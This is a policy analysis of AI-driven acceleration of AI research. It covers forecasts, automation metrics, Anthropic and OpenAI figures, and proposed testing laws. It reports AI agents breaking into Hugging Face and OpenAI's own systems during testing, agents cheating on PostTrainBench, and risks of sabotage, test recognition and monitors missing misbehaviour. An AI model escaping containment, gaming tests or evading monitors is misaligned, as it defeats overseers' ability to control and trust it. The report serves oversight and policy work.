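Ord expects AI to speed up the work that creates risks more than the work that reduces them. Each new model would also be a larger step beyond the last, so society would have less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. Chan and colleagues worry that people who no longer do the research themselves could lose the expertise they need to notice that something has gone wrong. This could happen just as systems become better able to escape containment, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

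One reply is that AI could speed up safety research and government too. Chan and colleagues accept this for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders both work mostly with software. They are less hopeful about biology. AI might design a virus and a vaccine equally fast, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient.

Physical limits also slow some of the dangers. Laboratories would still have to run experiments and factories would still have to obtain materials, so superhuman AI would not transform the whole economy overnight. Governments would therefore have much more time to deal with the effects of AI on jobs or industry than to oversee AI research, which takes place almost entirely on computers. To keep up with that research, they would probably have to rely on AI to monitor AI, and Chan and colleagues report that nobody yet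 knows how to do this reliably. Recent generations of models have become harder to oversee.

### Warning signs inside companies

Outsiders already have trouble getting the data they need. Whitfill and Wu pieced together salaries from job postings and Glassdoor, and had to guess which chips each company was using. Only the companies have figures on how they divide their R&D spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for automated researchers, and Chan and colleagues say researchers need those figures to estimate r properly.

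Outsiders can detect faster AI progress from what companies release, as Epoch AI did from published metrics. But they might detect it late, because a company that had made several years of progress in a few months could delay releasing the resulting products. Published results also don't show whether models improved because AI was getting better at research.

Whitfill and Cunningham credit the companies with releasing many useful figures in the first half of 2026, though they also list others the companies could publish. OpenAI itself argues that disclosing specific risks, incidents and safeguards isn't enough, and that the public needs to understand how AI is driving research inside the laboratories. But a company can stop publishing voluntary figures at any time, and it has the most reason to stop when they become alarming or commercially valuable.

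Access to the companies would not guarantee a clear warning. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning, but also shows that limited data cannot establish whether growth will eventually explode. An inspector might see generation times fall from six months to four and then to three without knowing whether they would keep falling. The inspector would still know far more than someone waiting for the next product launch.

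### The closing window

Forecasts differ by several years on how long governments have to act. Chan and colleagues extrapolate from METR's measurements that by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects lasting several months. Clark thinks AI will probably be able to build its successor by the end of 2028. In METR's *Notes* in February 2026, Thomas Kwa used a simple model to forecast 99 percent automation of AI R&D by around 2032. By these forecasts, governments have roughly two to six years, and perhaps some months more before the acceleration becomes extreme.

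How much time governments need depends on what they want to set up. A president can sign an order for emergency reporting in a day. It takes longer to hire people who can interpret the reports, and those people will need earlier figures for comparison. International verification would take longer still, since rival governments have to agree on inspections and develop equipment they all trust.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes the stronger claim that governments may permanently lose the ability to restrain AI, even if they later agree that they should. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers an international ban on training runs above a set amount of computing power. Such a ban is conceivable because frontier training needs a great many chips, and a fairly small number of large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing capacity, so inspectors would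 know where to look.

Better algorithms gradually undermine this plan by reducing the computing power needed for a given level of capability. Estimates of the reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If a dangerous model needs 10,000 chips to train today, a developer could train it in the same time with about 120 chips after four years at the slow rate, or with three chips after two years at the fast rate. No government could monitor every cluster that small.

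Automated research would speed up AI development and remove one of the remaining ways to control it. Relatively few people can currently advance the frontier, so governments could in principle restrict dangerous research by keeping track of them and interviewing them about their work. This would not work if a model could do the research. A few chips can run a model that took thousands to train, and the weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte. Training also leaves many copies on different machines. Even if a company deleted every copy of a dangerous model, nobody knows how it could prove this to a rival government.

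Barnett therefore classes creating such a model, along with algorithmic progress, as almost impossible to reverse. Governments could more easily undo other obstacles, such as political influence by AI companies or a state's refusal to admit inspectors. Preventing the steps that are hardest to reverse is therefore most urgent. Barnett recommends measures much less restrictive than a halt, including tracking chips, keeping their production in few places, developing ways to monitor their use and requiring companies to report what their models can do.

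This is a good argument for preserving the option of a halt, but it doesn't show that every kind of regulation must come early. Barnett acknowledges that the infrastructure would be less useful to a government that relied mainly on legal liability or company reports. A disclosure law passed in 2029 could still work after an international ban had become impossible to enforce. The field also has no reliable way to identify a point of no return in advance, which Barnett takes as a reason to act early. A sceptic could answer that the same reasoning would justify acting early against almost any danger with an unknown deadline, so the case depends on limiting the burden of the precautions.

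### Rules that aim at the wrong thing

Acting early also means acting with less knowledge. Tadepalli notes that there is no agreed measure of how far AI research has been automated, and that each company reports different statistics. Barnett, who wants early action, admits that benchmarks often miss important abilities and are hard to translate into a level of risk. Legislators who set a numerical threshold now might choose one that later proves irrelevant.

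Tadepalli's own results show how this could happen. Efficiency had lower returns than the automation of new tasks in 80 percent of the simulations, which makes it the more likely bottleneck. A legislature might naturally focus on the share of research tasks that AI can do, but a rule that slowed the automation of new tasks could leave the overall acceleration unchanged, while a limit on efficiency gains might prevent it. Because the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, a regulator who limited efficiency gains might also target the wrong thing.

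Mistakes would do more harm than creating unnecessary paperwork. Chan and colleagues point out that restrictions could delay medical advances, and that a government could abuse badly designed powers to slow down every company except one it favoured.

These are weak reasons for refusing to collect information. Reports on efficiency, spending and generation times would help regulators notice if they were tracking the wrong measure. According to Tadepalli, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would alone remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model. If the acceleration never came, the companies would have spent some time on reporting, and the public would know more about an important industry.

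The objection is stronger against powers to slow or stop development. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare these powers in advance and activate them as evidence emerges, which avoids imposing limits before anyone knows whether they are needed. But someone still has to decide what evidence would be enough, and they concede they have no precise test for whether an intelligence explosion has begun.

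## Measuring how much AI research is done by AI

Without a precise test for an intelligence explosion, governments would have to rely on indirect measurements. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a March 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues, proposes 14. The table groups them by whether they measure what AI can do, how companies use it, how fast it improves or what resources go into research.

| Group | Metric | What it could show | Main weakness |
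|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Scores on AI research tests | Whether AI could do tasks such as replicating a paper | Real research is messier than the tests |
| Capability | People, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still add anything | Results depend on how skilled the people are |
| Capability | Staged sabotage | How often a company's monitors catch an AI told to subvert research | An AI following orders to misbehave may act unlike one that chooses to |
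| Capability | Misalignment tests | Whether AI tends to cheat, deceive or sabotage | Models may recognise the test and behave better |
| Use | Staff surveys | How much faster researchers think they work | Answers are subjective |
| Use | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI shapes choices such as starting a training run | Staff may understate it |
| Use | Researchers' time | Whether people now mostly direct and review AI | Software can't record thinking away from the screen |
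| Use | Defects in AI output | How many errors get past review | Existing checks may catch human errors more easily |
| Use | Subversion incidents | How often AI tries to undermine real research | AI may hide its attempts |
| Use | Permission lists | What AI may do without approval | Practice may differ from the written rules |
| Pace | Compute efficiency | How much less computing power the same result needs each year | The cause of the gain is unclear |
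| Resources | Number and performance of researchers | Whether fewer people can do the work | Hiring also depends on funding and the labour market |
| Resources | Distribution of computing power | Whether more of it goes to agents inside the company | Customer demand also changes the split |
| Resources | Capital share | Computing power as a share of R&D spending | Chip prices also change it |

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. If AI took a larger part in major decisions while its work contained more defects, the combination would be more worrying than either trend alone. Many of the metrics also measure automation only after it has happened.

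The companies would collect most of the data themselves, and might understate automation to avoid government intervention. Commercial sensitivity is another obstacle, which Chan and colleagues rate as low for benchmark scores and staff surveys but high for the distribution of computing power and AI's role in major decisions.

### Published figures

Anthropic and OpenAI publish some measurements of how much AI research is done by AI. Anthropic's fullest set is in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which covers AI's part in research, the oversight of agents and the allocation of computing power. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from IT之家, describes how Anthropic produced the measurements.

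| Measure | Figure | Date | Denominator or comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | Over 80% | May 2026 | Lines merged into Anthropic's production code | Anthropic |
| Code written by Claude | Over 90% | November 2026 | Code merged into Anthropic's codebase | Pistillo and colleagues |
| Code output | 8 times as much | Second quarter of 2026 | Lines a typical Anthropic engineer merged per day in 2024 | Anthropic |
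| Self-reported output | About 4 times as much | March 2026 | Output without AI, median answer of 130 Anthropic research staff | Anthropic |
| Success on open-ended tasks | 76% | May 2026 | Sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on such tasks | Anthropic |
| Work that AI leads | 26%, from under 1% in February | August 2026 | AI R&D work measured at Anthropic | Pistillo and colleagues, IT之家 |
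| Agent effort | 5.7 workdays, from 3.1 in mid-August | November 2026 | One human workday in OpenAI's research organisation | Pistillo and colleagues; OpenAI for August |
| Agent actions blocked | About 0.002% | August 2026 | More than 1 billion agent decisions at Anthropic | IT之家 |

### Tests of research ability

Benchmark scores are the easiest figures to obtain, but models soon reach the top of the scale, and the test then can't show whether the next model is slightly better or much better. CORE-Bench asks a model to reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code. According to Anthropic, models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, because METR had too few longer tasks to find the model's limit.

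Success rates on real work avoid this problem for a while. Claude's success rate on open-ended tasks rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent. But another Claude model decides which sessions succeeded, and staff choose which tasks to hand over. If staff give better models harder tasks, the success rate could stay flat while the models improve.

Anthropic and OpenAI also define success differently. Anthropic counts a session as a success only if Claude clearly succeeded without needing correction, while OpenAI's successes include tasks in which a person stepped in. Readers therefore can't tell from the success rates which company's agents are more independent.

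Research judgment is harder to test because there is often no agreed right answer. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which was shown how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

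Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly, so the 64 percent doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than its researchers. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's move was strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. The improvement between models is more informative than the 64 percent.

### Code volume

The share of code that AI writes depends on which code the company counts. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that AI wrote all of his code. Fortune (2026) reported that the figure was about 90 percent for the Claude Code product and 70 to 90 percent across Anthropic. Anthropic's later figure of over 80 percent covers only code merged into production, while its leaders' estimates of 90 percent or more include scripts and experiments. The remainder includes both code written by people and code that other software generated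 automatically.

A bigger problem is that the share can never exceed 100 percent. Suppose a team writes 100 lines a day by hand and AI writes 400, which makes the AI share 80 percent. If the team keeps writing 100 lines, the share changes like this:

| AI lines per day | AI share |
|---|---|
| 400 | 80% |
| 900 | 90% |
| 1,900 | 95% |
| 9,900 | 99% |

If human output stays constant while AI's share of research output rises from 80 to 99 percent, AI output has grown almost 25-fold, but the share has risen by only 19 points. After that, the most important changes would hardly affect the share. At a company at 99 percent, people might still choose every experiment, or agents might do that too.

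The total volume of code has no such ceiling, but AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives this as the reason for its guess that engineers whose code is 90 percent AI-written would be less than twice as productive. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in its lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

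A more direct method is to ask staff how much more they get done with AI. Anthropic considers the median answer of about fourfold plausible but probably somewhat high. But in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of Anthropic staff gave little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research also showed that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

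### The share of work that AI leads

Anthropic's automation index covers more than code. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work logs, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 at the finest level of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated its automation level. IT之家 reports that by August, AI led about 26 percent of the work, which corresponds to AL4.

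Part of the sharp rise from under 1 percent in February may come from using a cut-off. If many tasks were just short of "AI leads" in February, a modest improvement could move many of them into that category at once. Using Claude as both investigator and judge also risks consistent errors that a second Claude wouldn't detect.

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog argues that the fraction of work done by AI is a fairly useless measure because AI changes what work a company does. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce a class of errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Such work raises AI's share, but it doesn't replace any human research if the company would never have assigned anyone to it.

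The 26 percent figure also doesn't show how automation is spread across lines of research. Suppose two companies each have ten lines of research with 100 tasks apiece. At each company, AI leads 260 of the 1,000 tasks and works under close human direction on the rest. Both companies would report 26 percent, even if those 260 tasks were spread differently across the ten lines.

At the first company, AI leads 26 tasks in every line, so people closely direct most of the work in each. At the second, AI leads all 100 tasks in two lines, where people already only supervise and approve the work. It leads another 60 tasks across the other lines.

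The second company then makes one of those lines, the post-training of its next model, fully autonomous. The share of work that AI leads or does alone stays at 26 percent, because AI was already leading those tasks. The average automation level rises only from 3.26 to 3.36. The share of fully autonomous work shows the change by rising from zero to 10 percent, but it doesn't show that all of this work is in one line, or that this line is building the next model.

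Even the fully autonomous share could barely change when the decisive step is automated. If a person had kept one task in that line, choosing the next experiment, the share would have been 9.9 percent. Automating that task would add 0.1 points and remove the last person from the process. Chan and colleagues warn that removing a final human bottleneck could greatly accelerate progress while barely changing the metrics. The speedup may be large. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input, so without the waiting they would take about a fifth of the time.

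Most of this problem would disappear if companies reported automation separately for each line of research, along with the computing power each line used.

### Agents, reviewers and spending

OpenAI's ratio of agent workdays to human workdays has no upper limit, so it can keep rising even when the share of work done by agents is close to 100 percent. It rose by more than 80 percent in about three months. But it measures effort rather than results, so an agent that spends a day on a dead end raises it as much as one that spends the day making a discovery. A company could also raise it by running more agents on less valuable work.

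The ratio also indicates how much there is to oversee. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination, or one to two in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week. People read about 50 of these, or at most about one in a million. Automated monitors examine the rest, so this doesn't necessarily mean that oversight is failing. But neither the share that people read nor the 0.002 percent of actions blocked measures how much the monitors miss. To find that out, a company would have to stage sabotage attempts, as Chan and colleagues propose.

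Spending figures are also hard to interpret, because price changes can look like automation. If a company spends $6 billion of its R&D budget on computing power and $2 billion on everything else, its capital share is 75 percent. If chip prices then double and it buys the same number, the share rises to 86 percent without any additional automation. Headcount can understate automation, because researchers may become more valuable as AI multiplies what each can do. A company might keep hiring until shortly before it could do without them.

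Anthropic measured how it divided its computing power during one week in July 2026. It cautioned that safety research usually needs less computing power than frontier training, so the split doesn't directly show how much effort goes into safety. One week could also be unusual if it included a large training run.

### Whether research is speeding up

The most thorough attempt to measure how much AI speeds up progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to October, a small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark results, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

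The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the recent rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

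Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR estimates a speed-up of about two, but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

Estimates of this kind depend heavily on when the analyst thinks the trend changed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes an earlier Anthropic analysis of the same sort of index, in which the estimated speedup was 1.86 times if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6.

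AP (2026) reported that METR had found Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year before. METR's conclusion is narrower, because it concerns performance on well-specified tasks. Models might be improving more slowly at work with no clear answer, including much of the research that people still direct.

To attribute the speed-up to AI, METR had to consider other causes. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, with other factors probably more important in late 2025. If the 80 percent applies to the extra speed, and Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, then Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. If its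 rate has instead risen to 1.4 times the old one, which is the lower estimate, it would be progressing at about 1.08 times the old rate without AI, and AI would be adding only about a third of the old rate.

The 80 percent figure is a judgment, and the acceleration that came with reasoning models is a good reason to treat it with caution. The best scores on Epoch AI's index began growing 90 percent faster in April 2024, when AI was doing little of the research. METR's comparison period begins just before that change, so the latest acceleration comes on top of the earlier one.

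Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. It is therefore an incomplete indicator of the speed of AI progress, though it may seem cleaner than benchmarks.

Small differences in these estimates matter because Anthropic's rules treat a doubling of progress due to AI as a threshold. In August the company said publicly that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it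 plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interprets METR's later assessment as showing that Anthropic has crossed that threshold.

There is also no agreed way to estimate how much overall progress speeds up when researchers work faster. Anthropic has estimated that doubling progress would take an uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a roughly 40-fold uplift and argues that the figure is far too high. Its guess is that progress would double if AI helped as much as making researchers work five times as fast, and it cites another model that implies about eight times. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would have been nearly enough to double progress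 by Redwood's estimate, but far too small by Anthropic's. If the survey was roughly right, METR's estimate fits Redwood's conversion better, although the models available in October were also better than those the staff were describing in March.

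## Mandatory safety testing before models are used or released

Measures of automation describe a company's research as a whole, while a safety test examines one model. Several proposals would make such tests compulsory, but what that means depends on how legislators answer five questions:

- Which models need a test?
- Which dangers does it cover?
- When does it take place?
- Who carries it out?
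- What can the government do if a model fails?

One weak provision can make a testing law ineffective even if its other provisions are sound. A law might list sabotage of research among the dangers to test for, assign the testing to a competent outside laboratory and allow a regulator to block a model that fails. But if the law requires the test only at public release, the hypothetical model Heron can still spend four months writing training code before any outsider examines it.

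### Two company plans and two bills

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that AI should be regulated like aviation, with technical testing and auditing of frontier models and government power to block or reverse the release of unsafe ones. Anthropic had previously focused on transparency laws because the risks were too poorly understood in 2023 and 2024 to target well. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview persuaded Amodei that it was time for binding rules. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets out the details and gives legislators several enforcement options to choose from.

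On September 9, OpenAI urged Congress to pass mandatory national rules, based on what models can do, before it adjourned. The request appeared in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* by Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, who relied on OpenAI's June document *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) for the details. Stanciuc lists an alignment test before deployment among the demands, but Lehane describes it as OpenAI's own practice. The company introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation for its Astra model before wider internal use, and did not ask Congress to require the same of other companies.

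The more detailed of the two bills is the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. It grew out of a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The older bill is the Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democrat Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut.

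Neither bill had advanced far by September 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Legisletter's *S. 2938* listed no action on the Senate bill since September 29, 2025, when it was introduced and referred to the Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the floor by September 17. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of progress to disagreement in Congress and President Trump's opposition to regulation.

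| Choice | Anthropic | OpenAI | FRONTIER Act | Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^25 training operations, from developers with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI R&D spending | The most capable models, with no figure | Over 10^26 operations; licensed assessors examine only developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Over 10^26 operations |
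| Dangers | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated R&D that worsens these | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; misalignment; progress toward RSI | Mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage from weapons, autonomous crimes or a model evading control | Loss of control, deception, use by adversaries, threats to infrastructure, harm to civil liberties, competition and labour markets |
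| Moment | Risk reports at least every six months; published results at release | Before public release, plus periodic assessments | Continuing, with reports at least every six months | Before the model leaves the developer's custody |
| Tester | The developer, then an independent evaluator | CAISSI, plus certified outside assessors | Licensed private organisations | Department of Energy |
| After a failure | Options include fines and bans on deployment | No power to block | Emergency suspension if catastrophe is imminent | No power to block |

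### Which models and which dangers

Both bills and Anthropic's plan cover models based on the amount of computation used to train them. Companies know this figure before training begins, so the rule is easy to apply. But better algorithms would undermine it, as they would the ban that Barnett considers. Even at the slow rate of a threefold reduction in computation each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today would take only about 7 × 10^25 a year later, which is below the threshold in both bills.

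The FRONTIER Act would make this worse, because it would let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The Risk Evaluation Act would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition of a covered model, but the definition would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. The largest companies will probably keep training models above the threshold, so this matters more for their smaller models and for competitors that catch up using better methods.

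Lehane wants rules based on capability, and Anthropic suggests that legislators might move to a capability threshold later. But under such a threshold, somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law requires a test. Legislators could address this by requiring a short screening test for models above a low compute threshold, and a full examination only when the screening results are worrying.

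The proposals differ more on AI research itself. OpenAI lists progress toward RSI as a risk that companies should evaluate. Anthropic includes automated research and development, but only where it could accelerate or amplify the other three dangers on its list. The FRONTIER Act doesn't list AI research. An assessor could still consider it as a route to a model evading human control, but would have to justify this without explicit support in the text. The Risk Evaluation Act mentions "automated AI development capabilities" only among the findings that the Energy Secretary should summarise for Congress.

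A model that is excellent at AI research but otherwise harmless could therefore pass an examination under either bill. The examination could not cover the model's successor, which might be harmful but would not yet exist.

### Who tests, and with what power

Government testers can draw on classified information about weapons, which private laboratories mostly can't, but the government may not have enough testers. OpenAI proposes making CAISSI evaluation compulsory once the agency has enough expertise and capacity. Under its proposal, a developer could release a model anyway if CAISSI missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff or hardware. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that such a rule would bind companies only to the extent that CAISSI could keep up with every frontier release.

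Private assessors would be easier to expand, but a company might choose a lenient one. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators on the rigour of their public reasoning and assign highly rated ones at random. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would choose its own assessor from a licensed pool. An assessor could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it. Losing the licence would be the assessor's main risk, because it would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

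These assessors would examine the model as well as the company's safety framework, governance, monitoring and response to known risks. They would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records. This could reveal more about Heron's work on its successor than a two-week test of Heron would. But the bill sets no pass mark for the model. Safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves much to the assessor's judgment.

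The proposals disagree most openly about what should happen after a bad test result. Under OpenAI's plan, CAISSI would recommend safeguards, and the developer would still decide whether to release the model but would have to publish the findings and its response. Publication puts some pressure on the developer when customers might go elsewhere, but much less when the company itself is the only user. The plan is also in some tension with Lehane's later call for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, since such standards achieve little if nobody can enforce them.

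The Risk Evaluation Act would forbid developers from releasing a model unless they had taken part in the government's testing programme, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill requires only participation, so a developer that gave the Energy Department everything it requested could lawfully release its model the day after receiving a terrible report. The programme is meant to give Congress evidence for later regulation, which could go as far as nationalisation.

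Anthropic proposes fines, a ban on deploying further models until the company corrects the problem and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that penalties should depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. To guard against political favouritism, the framework suggests that the agency might have to go through the courts, and might also have to rely on specified violations rather than its own assessment of the risk. The second safeguard would give outside evaluators a lot of power. If they found a model acceptable, the agency could challenge their qualifications or access, but it could not block the model merely because its own experts disagreed.

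The FRONTIER Act separates routine assessment from the power to intervene. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend its development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed if the Secretary made a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

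These are serious powers, but "imminent" is a demanding condition. Evidence that a model was speeding up AI research, or that it sometimes hid its mistakes, would probably not meet it. An order would normally also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. It is less clear whether it would cover a successor whose training code the suspended model had written. If Heron had built the pipeline without supplying the data, Heron's developer could argue that the order did not cover the successor.

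### Why timing matters most

The aviation comparison is least helpful on timing. An aircraft that hasn't received its certificate carries no passengers and doesn't design the next aircraft. An unreleased AI model may already be doing much of its developer's research. Legislators could require a test at several points:

| Timing of the test | Harm it could prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
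| Before any internal use | A dangerous model starting work on its successor | Harm during training or during the test |
| Before wider internal use | Thousands of agents working across the company | Harm caused while a small group uses the model |
| Before public release | Misuse by customers | Months of internal use |
| At fixed intervals | Risks that appear after an earlier test | Anything that happens between two tests |

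A safety test at public release can miss harm that a model causes before then. In one case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test, and says the models went to "extreme lengths" to obtain the answers.

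Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how agents had earlier gained access to parts of OpenAI's own systems, also during testing. The models in the Hugging Face breach were trying to complete the task they had been given, and apparently had no plan to attack Hugging Face in particular.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Rep. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, mentioned that week's escape when supporting the bill, according to Obernolte's office.

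A compulsory test before public release would not have applied to the unreleased model. The central requirement in OpenAI's plan has this gap, although the plan also calls for periodic assessments of highly capable internal deployments. The Risk Evaluation Act has the same gap because it defines "deploy" as providing access outside the developer's custody. The bill separately requires companies to take part in the programme once they have taken steps to begin a training run, so the Energy Secretary could probably ask for an unreleased model's weights. But nothing would require the company to wait for a test before using that model.

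Under Anthropic's plan, six-monthly risk reports would cover any internal models that were substantially riskier than those on the market. It is less clear whether the proposed power to prohibit "deployment" would extend to internal models, because the framework elsewhere uses that word for both internal and external use. A statute would need to settle this, since a company could otherwise keep using a prohibited model for its own research.

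The FRONTIER Act deals with internal use most directly. Its assessments cover internal use, emergency orders can stop it, and large developers would have to send the government a summary of the resulting risks about every three months. The earlier warning signs at OpenAI might also have triggered a report within 72 hours, since the bill counts "loss of control" as a critical safety incident, but it doesn't define the term. The Institute for Security and Technology warns about this kind of vagueness, noting that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of the incidents it covers.

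A rule requiring a test before internal use would not obviously have prevented the break-in either, because the break-in happened during a test. To learn what a model can do, evaluators often have to remove some of its safeguards and encourage it to try hard. A testing mandate therefore needs rules for containing the model during the test. Lehane reports that OpenAI has since isolated its research systems more strongly and monitored models more closely during evaluations. Anthropic would require outside evaluators to have security that matches the sensitivity of their access.

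Setting up the system would also take time. If the FRONTIER Act took effect on January 1, 2027, officials would have 180 days to write licensing rules. Even if they licensed a suitable assessor on the last of those days, the largest companies would have another year to hire one, until the middle of 2028. The first assessment report might not arrive until the end of 2028, by which time Clark thinks AI will probably be able to build its successor. The companies could move faster, and the emergency powers would not depend on the assessors, but without their reports the Commerce Secretary would have less evidence to justify using those powers.

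### Testing a model's ability to do AI research

To test whether a model could help build its successor, testers usually give it small research problems. RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, contains seven problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. METR gave the same problems to AI agents and human experts. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with a total of 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents.

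The result depended heavily on how much time everyone had. A regulator who looked only at the two-hour scores would have thought AI had overtaken human researchers, but humans still did better in the longer attempts. Agents have since become much better at long tasks. Lehane says they can now do some work that would take a skilled researcher several days, so RE-Bench's problems are too short to show where current models stop being useful.

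PostTrainBench, from early 2026, tests something closer to the process that worries people about RSI. An agent receives a small base model, one graphics processor and ten hours to improve the model's score on a chosen benchmark. It can search the web, collect data and decide how to train the model. In the first published results, the best agent averaged 23.2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for the developers' own post-trained versions of the same models. On the narrower task of using software tools correctly, an agent's model scored 89 percent, compared with 67 percent for the developer's version.

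Some agents cheated by training the model on the test questions or by downloading a finished model instead of training one. A tester who recorded only the final score might have mistaken this for research ability. The cheating is also a useful finding, because an agent that takes such shortcuts when building a real successor could produce a model that looks much better than it is.

OpenAI has tested models on debugging problems from its own history that each delayed a major project by at least a day. The model gets the code and records from the time and must work out what went wrong. GPT-5 solved almost none of them in August 2025. These problems are harder to prepare for than public benchmarks, and they come from real frontier research. But outsiders can't easily check whether they are representative, because OpenAI chose them and keeps them private.

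All these scores predate the strongest models of late 2026. Newer scores would still leave much uncertain, because each problem comes with a goal someone has already chosen, methods found on small models may not work on large ones, and a high score doesn't show how much a company's research would speed up.

A low score on a test of research skill doesn't prove that an agent is safe, because a mediocre researcher might still be able to slip a flaw into its successor's training data. A test for recursive self-improvement would therefore have to cover both research skill and sabotage, which require different safeguards.

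Companies usually want high benchmark scores, but they have an incentive to score low on this test because a high score could bring delays and extra rules. A company could lower the score without lying, by giving the agent poor tools or too little time. So the tester, not the company, should choose the tools and the time limit, and should have enough computing power to let the agent do its best.

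### What a test can miss

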